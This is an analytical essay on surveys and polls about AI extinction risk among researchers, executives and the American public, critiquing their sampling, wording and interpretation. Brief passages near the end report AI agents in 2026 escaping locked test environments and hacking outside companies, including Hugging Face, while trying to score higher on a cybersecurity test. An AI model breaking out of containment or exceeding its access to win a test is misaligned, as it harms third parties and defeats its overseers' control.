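About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 answered. In 2024, 2,052 out of 19,874 answered, or 10%, and AI Impacts then removed 472 people it had invited by mistake. Dominitz and Manski's worst-case calculation is of little help with a response rate that low, because the share of all invited researchers who would have put the risk at 10% or more could be anywhere between 5% and 95%.

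AI Impacts tried to make sure that worried researchers wouldn't answer more often than others. It wrote to every author it could find, and the 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". It sent many reminders and paid respondents, typically $50 each. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few people could have quit because of the questions on extinction.

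The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. Another 10.3% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs, and this group should include nearly all the AI risk researchers. Even if everyone in this group gave a high number, removing them would only shift the median to the answer that was previously at about the 45th percentile. In 2023, that answer was also 5%.

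The 2024 median of 10% would fail the same test. Only 51% of the answers were 10% or higher, so removing the tenth of respondents who gave the highest answers would push the median below 10%. "At least 5%" is a much safer summary of the series than "10%".

These checks test whether worried people were more likely to respond, but they are less informative about researchers who ignored the email because they find the subject silly. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why, but only 12 people used it. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as more support for slowing AI down. Other groups were also underrepresented, which skewed the results in different directions. Women answered at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates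 also answered less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences on the list.

Some readers had a more basic objection, that people who write conference papers aren't experts on extinction. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader doubted that everyone in so broad a group was really an expert. Another replied that the aim was to survey people who do machine learning, and that "expert" didn't imply special knowledge of risk, which is a fair description of what the surveys measure.

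### What worries researchers most

The UCL team wanted to know what researchers would say if nobody suggested a catastrophe to them. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sampled people who wrote AI papers dated January 2020 to February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication. This group is broader than the one covered by AI Impacts' list of conferences, and includes people from other sciences who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. The survey ran for a month in summer 2024, in English only. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

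O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people at random from their list. They report a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 people (5.3%) finished it, and the team used 4,260 responses (4.3%). Grace uses the last figure when she compares UCL's "4%" with her own 15%, which is the share who answered at least one question. It is fairer to compare the shares who reached the end, which were 5.3% for UCL and 14% for AI Impacts in 2023. UCL's rate is perhaps lower partly because it didn't pay anyone. Grace also criticises the UCL team for leaving out 20% of the completed surveys, but her own fourth survey left out 23% of its replies.

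The main question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents wrote 3,718 answers in their own words. The researchers sorted these by hand into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three. The table shows the five most common worries and all those similar to what AI Impacts asked about.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
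| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% is about 126 people, a narrower group than AI Impacts' question covers, because answers about losing control of AI or human disempowerment are in other categories. Adding those two categories gives up to 8.4%, and adding "advanced AI" and "safety" gives up to 12.0%, which would be higher than any single worry on the list. These totals are upper limits because one answer can be in several categories. Combining categories raises the totals for other worries too. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However the categories are combined, most researchers named something other than a catastrophe caused by AI itself.

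On the whole, the respondents were optimistic, with 87% saying that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks and 9% saying the risks were greater. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worried too much, and 7% of them mentioned hype, compared with 4% of university researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers with the British public, using questions from existing polls.

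### How 3% and 5% can both be true

A researcher can think AI might cause human extinction and still name a different risk as their greatest worry. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction or something similar, and a 95% chance that it will fill the internet with convincing lies. Asked for one worry, this researcher might well say "misinformation", because it is nearer and more certain. If all researchers answered this way, their median estimate for extinction or something similar would be 5%, but none of them would name existential risk as their greatest worry.

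This may be rational, but it means people aren't worrying in proportion to expected harm. A 5% chance that 8 billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which is worse than almost anything misinformation is likely to do. Someone who took the 5% literally and ranked their worries by expected deaths would put extinction first. Most people don't worry that way, and they also tend to worry about things they see at work or could do something about.

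The high answers are harder to explain. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 26% of respondents gave a probability of 25% or more. It would be strange to believe that there is a one-in-four chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment and worry more about a chatbot's mistakes. Yet even the broadest count of the UCL answers gives a total of only 12%. Some of the people who gave high numbers may have had a mild or distant kind of disempowerment in mind, or given a figure without much thought. The two samples also differ, and with response rates of 10% and 5%, either could contain too many or too few worried people. Asking the same researchers both questions would show how much of the gap comes from the questions, but nobody has done this.

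### The dispute between the two teams

O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts framed its 2023 survey in ways that "undermine the value of its findings". They point out that the organisation focuses on existential risk. They also object to asking researchers for forecasts at all. In their view, this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and excludes people who think about risk in other ways.

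On the first point, Grace had already looked for signs that the organisation's name affected who answered. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts, and some with none. All the combinations of logos got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She warns that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. She also denies that the survey had to please its funders. She writes that money for this work was easy to find, and that much of it went on paying respondents to *reduce* bias.

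This deals with who responded, but a sponsor also chooses the questions. AI Impacts, which is interested in existential risk, asked for the probability of extinction, while an organisation interested in the public's relationship with science asked about worries and responsibility. Each got a headline result about its own subject. That doesn't make either result false, but few of AI Impacts' respondents would have volunteered a probability of extinction if they hadn't been asked for one.

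Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough guesses and probably unreliable, but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. Second, governments have to make decisions that depend on guesses about the future, and it is better to have guesses from many well-informed people than from whoever is in charge. The first reason is stronger because it only requires respondents to report their views honestly, while the second requires them to guess better than other people, which the surveys can't show.

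The middle half of the 2024 answers ranged from 1% to 25%, which makes the complaint that probabilities hide disagreement unconvincing. But researchers can't use a probability to say that the real problem is the power of a few companies, although half the respondents in 2023 did get questions about inequality, misinformation and authoritarian rulers before any mention of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues go further than their data allows when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. In their survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable and 24% disagreed. They didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had different things in mind, but half of them evidently expect more than another ordinary technology.

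### Two views among 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind people's risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. The sample also included machine learning students, some LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that Field attended. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements taken from common objections to AI safety.

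Respondents who thought that future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" were more likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to say that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls this the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view. This disagreement continues the argument between Samuel, who thought a machine could have no intentions except its programmer's, and those who thought machines might escape control.

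Field describes these as two clusters of experts, but the analysis shows only which statements go together. Field linked two statements if the correlation between them was at least 0.25. At that threshold, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many people could hold a mixture of both views. The totals suggest that they do, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both.

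Field also tested how well respondents knew four concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract says that 21% "had heard of" it, which doesn't match the results.) Another concept was scalable oversight, ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this concept, 15% thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

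Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they don't know the research. The 15% is weak support for this, since only about 25 people knew the concept and 15% of them is about four people. Some of those who knew it were safety researchers, who learn these terms for their work and probably chose the work because they were worried. Field gives safety researchers' share as 9.3%, which probably means eight people, because the percentages for the different careers match whole numbers out of 86 but not out of 111.

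An experiment in the survey tested the idea more directly. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of four texts to read. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. So Field found no clear evidence that reading about the danger makes experts more worried. However, only 87 people were left at that stage, about 22 per text, and they read for less than five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

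### AI specialists and superforecasters

Conference authors know about AI but have no proven skill at forecasting. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other over several months.

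The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. AI specialists gave a 12% chance, and superforecasters about 2%, that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The two groups spent months reading each other's arguments, but their forecasts were hardly any closer by the end of the tournament.

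The AI specialists' 3% is fairly close to the 5% that conference authors gave in 2023 for the next 100 years, especially since the tournament asked only about extinction and the AI Impacts survey also included disempowerment. The superforecasters' estimate differs more from both. Estimates within the tournament also varied enormously. Leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, the lowest 5% of the estimates for extinction were under about one in a million, and the highest 5% were over 37%.

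The tournament can't settle the disagreement because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet. Neither the superforecasters' record on short-term questions nor the specialists' knowledge of AI shows which group was right.

The institute has since started a panel that should provide better evidence. It asks experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific numerical predictions about AI, then checks over time how accurate they were. In late spring 2026, it asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The article calls the institute's polling the best attempt at such forecasts known to its writer, and concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are still worryingly high. The panel's shorter-term predictions, such as what AI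 systems can do by a given year, will show which members understand the technology's progress. They won't settle how likely a catastrophe is, because someone can predict next year's models correctly and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of them.

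## What technology executives and company staff say

AI Impacts and the UCL team each invited AI researchers from a list and could report how many answered. No comparable survey seems to exist of people who run or work for frontier AI companies. Pollsters have asked chief executives in other industries about AI, and a careful survey of technology founders didn't ask about AI risk. Pew Research Center has surveyed AI experts, but they weren't a sample of executives. Most of the evidence about views within AI companies therefore comes from open letters and public statements.

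### Yale's polls of chief executives

In June 2023, the Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld polled chief executives at a virtual summit, and 119 responded. *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* (Egan, CNN) reports that 34% said AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8% said it could in five. The other 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried".

Many of the respondents ran companies outside technology, including Walmart and Coca-Cola. Fortune (2023) describes the summit as invitation-only, so the respondents were Sonnenfeld's guests who chose to answer. A random sample of 119 people would have a margin of error of about 9 points, but this sample was not random.

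The answer options also left no obvious choice for a chief executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in thirty years. The phrase "could potentially" covers even very small chances, so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could truthfully pick "ten years".

In the same poll, 58% said that the potential catastrophe from AI was not overstated, and 42% said that it was. If everyone answered both questions, about 69 people said AI could never destroy humanity and about 69 said the catastrophe was not overstated, so at least 19 of the 119 must have given both answers, which seem to conflict. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, such as mass unemployment, or they may have answered in a hurry. A larger share, 87%, said that the opportunity from AI was not overstated.

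Sonnenfeld polled executives again in September 2026, at a closed meeting in Washington. President Trump had just called the danger from AI a hoax, and 93% of respondents said he was wrong, according to jabarpos.id's *Ancaman AI Bukan Hoaks Ini Kata Bos Besar*, an Indonesian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. While 88% thought he should raise cooperation on AI safety guidelines with China, about three-quarters expected he wouldn't push for shared limits.

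Dozens of executives attended. Yale's Washington meeting a year earlier had 70 respondents, according to Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025), and 93% of a group that size would be about 65 people. Many again came from outside Silicon Valley, such as the heads of the toolmaker Snap-on and the glassmaker Corning.

The two polls don't show that worry rose from 42% to 93%. Anyone who thinks the danger is small but real would reject the word "hoax", including some who told Sonnenfeld in 2023 that they weren't worried. The polls have an advantage over speeches because they are anonymous, and many of the executives in Washington were reluctant to contradict the Trump administration in public.

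### Surveys about AI in business

Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) asked three groups the same questions in April 2026: 105 senior people at organisations with at least 500 employees, about 100 institutional investors and analysts, and 1,000 American adults.

| | Corporate leaders | Investors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be a net positive for society within five years | 90% | 76% | 70% |
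| Most likely effect on jobs in 2–3 years: fewer entry-level positions | 52% | 60% | 29% |
| Most likely effect on jobs in 2–3 years: large-scale losses | 22% | 20% | 30% |
| Companies should spend over 5% of AI investment on displaced workers | 17% | 43% | 58% |

All three groups ranked safety and security as their top concern about AI. But when Just Capital asked which safety risks were most threatening, the groups put misinformation and malicious use first and loss of control lower. AI researchers gave a similar order when the UCL team asked what worried them most.

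The leaders were not specifically from technology companies, and Just Capital found them through a firm that sells access to expert consultants. It included members of the public only if they used AI or had some interest in it, which excluded about one in five adults. Those people are probably less keen on AI than other adults, so the real gap in optimism between leaders and the public may be wider than 20 points.

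Just Capital also reports that the share of leaders expecting large-scale job losses "jumped 70%" in three months. It rose from 13% to 22%, a difference of about nine people in a group of 105. Two random samples of that size could easily differ that much by chance.

Larger surveys of executives cover other harms. The Conference Board's *CEOs Start 2026 on Edge, Citing Uncertainty as Top Threat* (2026) surveyed more than 1,700 executives and found that 30% of the chief executives among them (38% in the US) expected AI to have a negative impact on their own companies that year. A chief executive could expect this because a competitor was using AI better, without worrying about society.

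ZDNET's *The top AI fear for 6000 tech pros isnt losing their jobs* (2026) describes a survey of technology workers in which the most common fear was more work for the same pay. Lenny's Newsletter, which published the survey, found that founders were the happiest people in the industry. These answers are about workload and morale.

Pollsters could easily ask technology leaders better questions, such as those in a survey on AI and national security that IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* summarises. In that survey, 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. Both questions specify the harm and the date, and the second also specifies a probability. The survey was about national security, so its results can't stand in for a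 poll of technology leaders.

### The founders' survey

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) surveyed technology leaders using a proper sampling frame in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, so such a survey is possible. Malhotra told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that before they began there was "no hard data" on what technology elites believed about politics.

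The researchers drew their sample from Crunchbase, a professionally run database of people in the technology industry. In February 2017 they tried to reach 4,245 randomly chosen founders and chief executives, and 691 (16%) responded. They dropped 88 people who were neither citizens nor residents of the US. The median respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital. Founders whose companies had closed were underrepresented, probably because their email addresses no longer worked. The researchers also asked 1,636 members of the public the same questions.

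None of the questions was about AI risk; the closest were about regulating drones, self-driving cars and internet companies. On regulation in general, the founders' views were close to those of donors to the Republican Party. 82% thought it was too difficult to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. But 61% were Democrats, and 83% supported higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year, which many of them might have had to pay.

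Broockman and colleagues concluded that financial interest explains only part of technology founders' opposition to regulation. They surveyed Stanford undergraduates and found that computer science students already held many of the founders' views, while biology students didn't. Their experiments also linked the founders' opposition partly to a general liking for markets and entrepreneurs.

These results are nearly ten years old and predate the current AI companies' products. They also cover founders of all kinds of technology companies, so they are a poor guide to what people at Anthropic or OpenAI think about AI risk today. But the response rate was about the same as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so the method could work again with different questions.

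### Two open letters

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and senior executives from Google and Microsoft signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence, which Egan quotes, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

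The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, came from employees of companies that build frontier AI. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) put the total two days later at 1,273 "verified" signatories, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 at the beginning of August. By September, Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) reported "thousands".

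This letter is also a single sentence. CNN's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), is stronger than the text supports. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing development down if that ever becomes necessary. An employee who thinks a slowdown is unnecessary today, and perhaps always will be, could still sign.

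The 1,324 signatories came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, but also from Meta, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Glass.ai's count of 11,000 people covers only the first four companies, so dividing the first number by the second, which gives about 12%, does not show what share of staff signed.

A correct staff total would solve only part of the problem, because nobody knows how many employees saw the letter and decided not to sign. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees sign, they could be 80% of those who saw the letter (if 125 saw it) or 10% (if all 1,000 did).

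An employee who read the letter and didn't sign it may still have agreed with it. Some people dislike signing anything in public, and others may have objected to the wording or to involving the US government. A signature can also be weaker evidence of an employee's views than it seems. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it himself. Employees at those two companies were agreeing with their employer, which takes less courage than contradicting it and might even help their careers.

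More than 1,300 people at AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter saying publicly that the world may need a way to slow AI development. At least that many people in the industry therefore hold this view, which someone could have dismissed before the letter as the opinion of a few eccentrics.

### What the leaders said in 2026

Altman's public position changed after July, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman had been a leading supporter of faster AI development, but he has since said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

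Amodei's warnings concern several harms. Anthropic didn't join other companies in signing a letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Willison reports that Amodei instead stressed the danger of authoritarian governments overtaking the US in AI, and of people using models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. In September he and Altman both called for slower development. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reports that the two urged world leaders later that month to cooperate, warning that AI could outpace people's ability to control it.

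Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has argued that today's models behave fairly well but that the hardest part of alignment, supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, is mostly still to come. Financial Express reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before 2030. Coxon was well placed to hear his colleagues' views, but his remark doesn't show how many of them believe this or how likely they think it is.

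Other technology leaders think such warnings do harm. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, said in early 2026 that talk of the end of the world was discouraging investment that would make AI safer and more useful. His point is reasonable for some risks, because a more reliable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes and making it reliable takes money. It applies less to loss of control, where the worry is that investment improves models' capabilities faster than their safety.

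Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible" in 2017 and has since opposed a general slowdown. A person can hold this view and still take safety seriously. Any company can delay its own product if tests go badly, and stopping everyone would also delay medical and scientific uses. The argument's weakness is that it relies on each company to stop in time while its competitors carry on.

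Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more technical objection. He argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world and can't plan well. He also argues that a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence, and that engineers can build limits into a machine's objectives. The second argument resembles Samuel's 1960 reply to Wiener, and neither covers badly stated objectives.

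### The argument about motives

Huang has also said that chief executives who ask governments for AI regulation have a conflict of interest. Warning that its product is dangerously powerful could help a company, because customers may conclude that the product is powerful and because regulation often costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. Mandatory tests that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he found it a "bit weird" that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them".

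Trump drew a stronger conclusion, declaring the danger a hoax in a post quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. In the post, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. His question supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because if strict regulation could bankrupt these companies, their leaders would have little reason to ask for it unless they believed the warnings.

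People who offer reassurance about AI also have commercial interests. A slowdown in AI development would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. LeCun now runs a start-up developing an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors agree that language models are a dead end. However, he held that opinion long before he founded the company. Trump has bought millions of dollars' worth of shares in companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, according to The New Republic.

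A statement that serves the speaker's commercial interest may still be true, but it is weaker evidence of what the speaker believes, because the speaker might have made it without believing it. Cases in which belief and commercial interest conflict would provide better evidence.

Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He is therefore unlikely to have invented the worry to advertise ChatGPT, though this doesn't show that everything he has said since is sincere.

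Actions that hurt a company's business are also evidence of how seriously its leaders take AI risk. Altman said that the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked two other companies, forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The pause presumably delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, but the hacks also gave it legal reasons to pause. Pausing without a scandal, while competitors continued, would be much stronger evidence.

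The companies' failure to pause is weak evidence that their executives are insincere, because the companies face the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline. Two companies might both be better off if both slowed down. But if one slows alone, it loses customers and researchers to the other, so each keeps going whatever it expects the other to do. A chief executive in this position can sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to go first. This may be why the July letter concentrated on tools. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes the aim as a "verifiable" brake, which would let each company check that the others had slowed down.

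The details of the rules a company supports can give further evidence of whether it is motivated by concern about risk or by self-interest. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale "distillation", which means training a model on the output of another developer's model. That could keep dangerous abilities away from hostile governments, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheap copies, so either motive could explain its position. Support for a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be harder to explain by self-interest.

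AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September, after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had called for slower development. The fall is rough evidence against the idea that warnings are simply good publicity for the industry, and it is consistent with the charge that reassurance protects the value of AI companies. But one day's share prices can't show whether one company gained customers or political influence at the others' expense.

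Private statements would be the most direct evidence. Leaders' public remarks could be compared with their internal emails, their testimony under oath and the risk warnings that listed companies must give investors. An anonymous survey of staff would help too. Each company has a complete list of its employees, so it could let an outside organisation draw a random sample and ask them for the probability of a clearly defined harm. If employees gave much lower figures than their leaders' speeches suggest, the publicity charge would look stronger. The charge against leaders who offer reassurance would look stronger if their staff gave much higher figures than those leaders' speeches suggest.

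## What the public says

Pollsters survey the public about AI far more often than anyone surveys technology executives. In late September 2026, 73% of American adults in one poll were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, 33% of adults in another poll thought there was a high risk of human extinction from AI. Both polls used random samples, and most of the gap between their results probably comes from differences in the questions they asked.

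### American polls in autumn 2026

For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the respondents, 73% were very or somewhat concerned (38% and 35%), 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

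The 33% comes from a poll that Ipsos ran for ABC News and *The Washington Post* from 9 to 13 October, with 2,545 respondents. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* carries ABC's report. Ipsos asked about several possible consequences of the growth of AI, and these shares of respondents called each one a "high risk":

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
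- the elimination of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- more economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development from 24 to 28 September (TRT Haber, *ABD'lilerin yüzde 64'ü yapay zekanın çok hızlı geliştiğini düşünüyor*). Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

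Two other September polls used YouGov's opt-in panel. For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. In the *Economist*/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

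### Why 73% and 33% can both be right

A gap of 40 points is too large to be due to chance, because with samples of this size the margin of error on the difference between the two results is about 4 points. Opinion is also unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks.

The Quinnipiac question is very easy to agree with because it is about *future* systems that *could potentially* threaten survival, and a threat to survival may never lead to extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could be concerned about it and still tell Ipsos that the risk isn't high. If both polls are accurate, at least 40% of Americans are concerned about human survival but don't see a high risk of extinction.

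The headline figures are also calculated differently. The 73% is the total for the top two of Quinnipiac's four answers, while the 33% includes only people who chose "high risk". In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% chose the top answer, "very concerned", which is much closer to 33%. But someone who is very concerned wouldn't necessarily choose "high risk", because how much people worry doesn't always match how likely they think the harm is.

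A third poll used a more detailed scale. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The headline figure could therefore be 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers are combined. The 37% is close to the Ipsos result, and the 63% is closer to Quinnipiac's.

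| Poll (2026) | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | At least a significant risk | 37% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Very concerned about human survival | 38% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
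| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

These answers can't be converted into probabilities. "High risk" might mean a chance above 50% to one respondent and above 5% to another, since even 5% is a lot when the outcome is extinction. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome, but there is no way to tell how that researcher would have answered the Ipsos poll.

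The surrounding questions may also have affected the answers. Ipsos asked about extinction together with hacking, job losses and inequality. A respondent who has just called hacking a high risk may choose a milder answer for extinction to show that it seems less likely. Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) or about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). If that question came before the one about survival, people would already have been thinking about dangerous AI when they answered. Pollsters can measure such effects by reversing the order of the questions for a random half of the sample.

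### What survives a change of wording

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that asked whether people viewed AI positively or negatively. Max Roser, the founder of the data website Our World in Data, included only surveys with random samples. They were run by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, and in every one, more people were negative than positive.

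The ratio of negative to positive answers depended on the question. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. More concerned was the answer of 52%, while 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both, a ratio of almost six to one. In the October Ipsos poll, almost everyone chose one side: 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, a ratio of 1.4 to one.

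The two results suggest that many people who give a middle answer would lean in favour of AI if they had to choose. The negative share is 5 points higher in the Ipsos poll than in the Pew poll, while the positive share is 33 points higher. But the questions also differ in other ways, and a person can be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and still think that it does society more good than harm. Roser's main finding is robust, but Pew's ratio makes opinion look more one-sided than it probably is.

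Strong feelings are mostly negative too. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

Polls are less clear on whether people expect AI to be bad for them personally. In the Ipsos poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. When Pew asked in February about the next 20 years, more people expected a negative than a positive effect, both on society and on themselves (Pew Research Center, *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative*, 2026). People who find a chatbot useful today may still worry about their jobs in the future.

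Support for slowing or pausing AI development also varied across three polls, but it was well ahead of opposition in each. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety and 47% wanted them to slow down, a total of 77%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% said that slowing down would be a good thing and 13% called it a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The remaining third were unsure or didn't answer. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause, which is a stronger measure than a slowdown, and 31% wanted development to continue.

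Roser left out opt-in polls because they can be very inaccurate. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked its random panel the same question, only 3% did. Some opt-in panel members click through surveys carelessly, which most inflates answers that few people sincerely give. If Public First used such a panel, the 17% who think that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity may include people who weren't reading the questions, though careless answers would affect the 63% less.

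### Did the summer's incidents change opinion?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The best evidence of how these incidents affected public opinion would be polls that asked similar samples the same question before and after.

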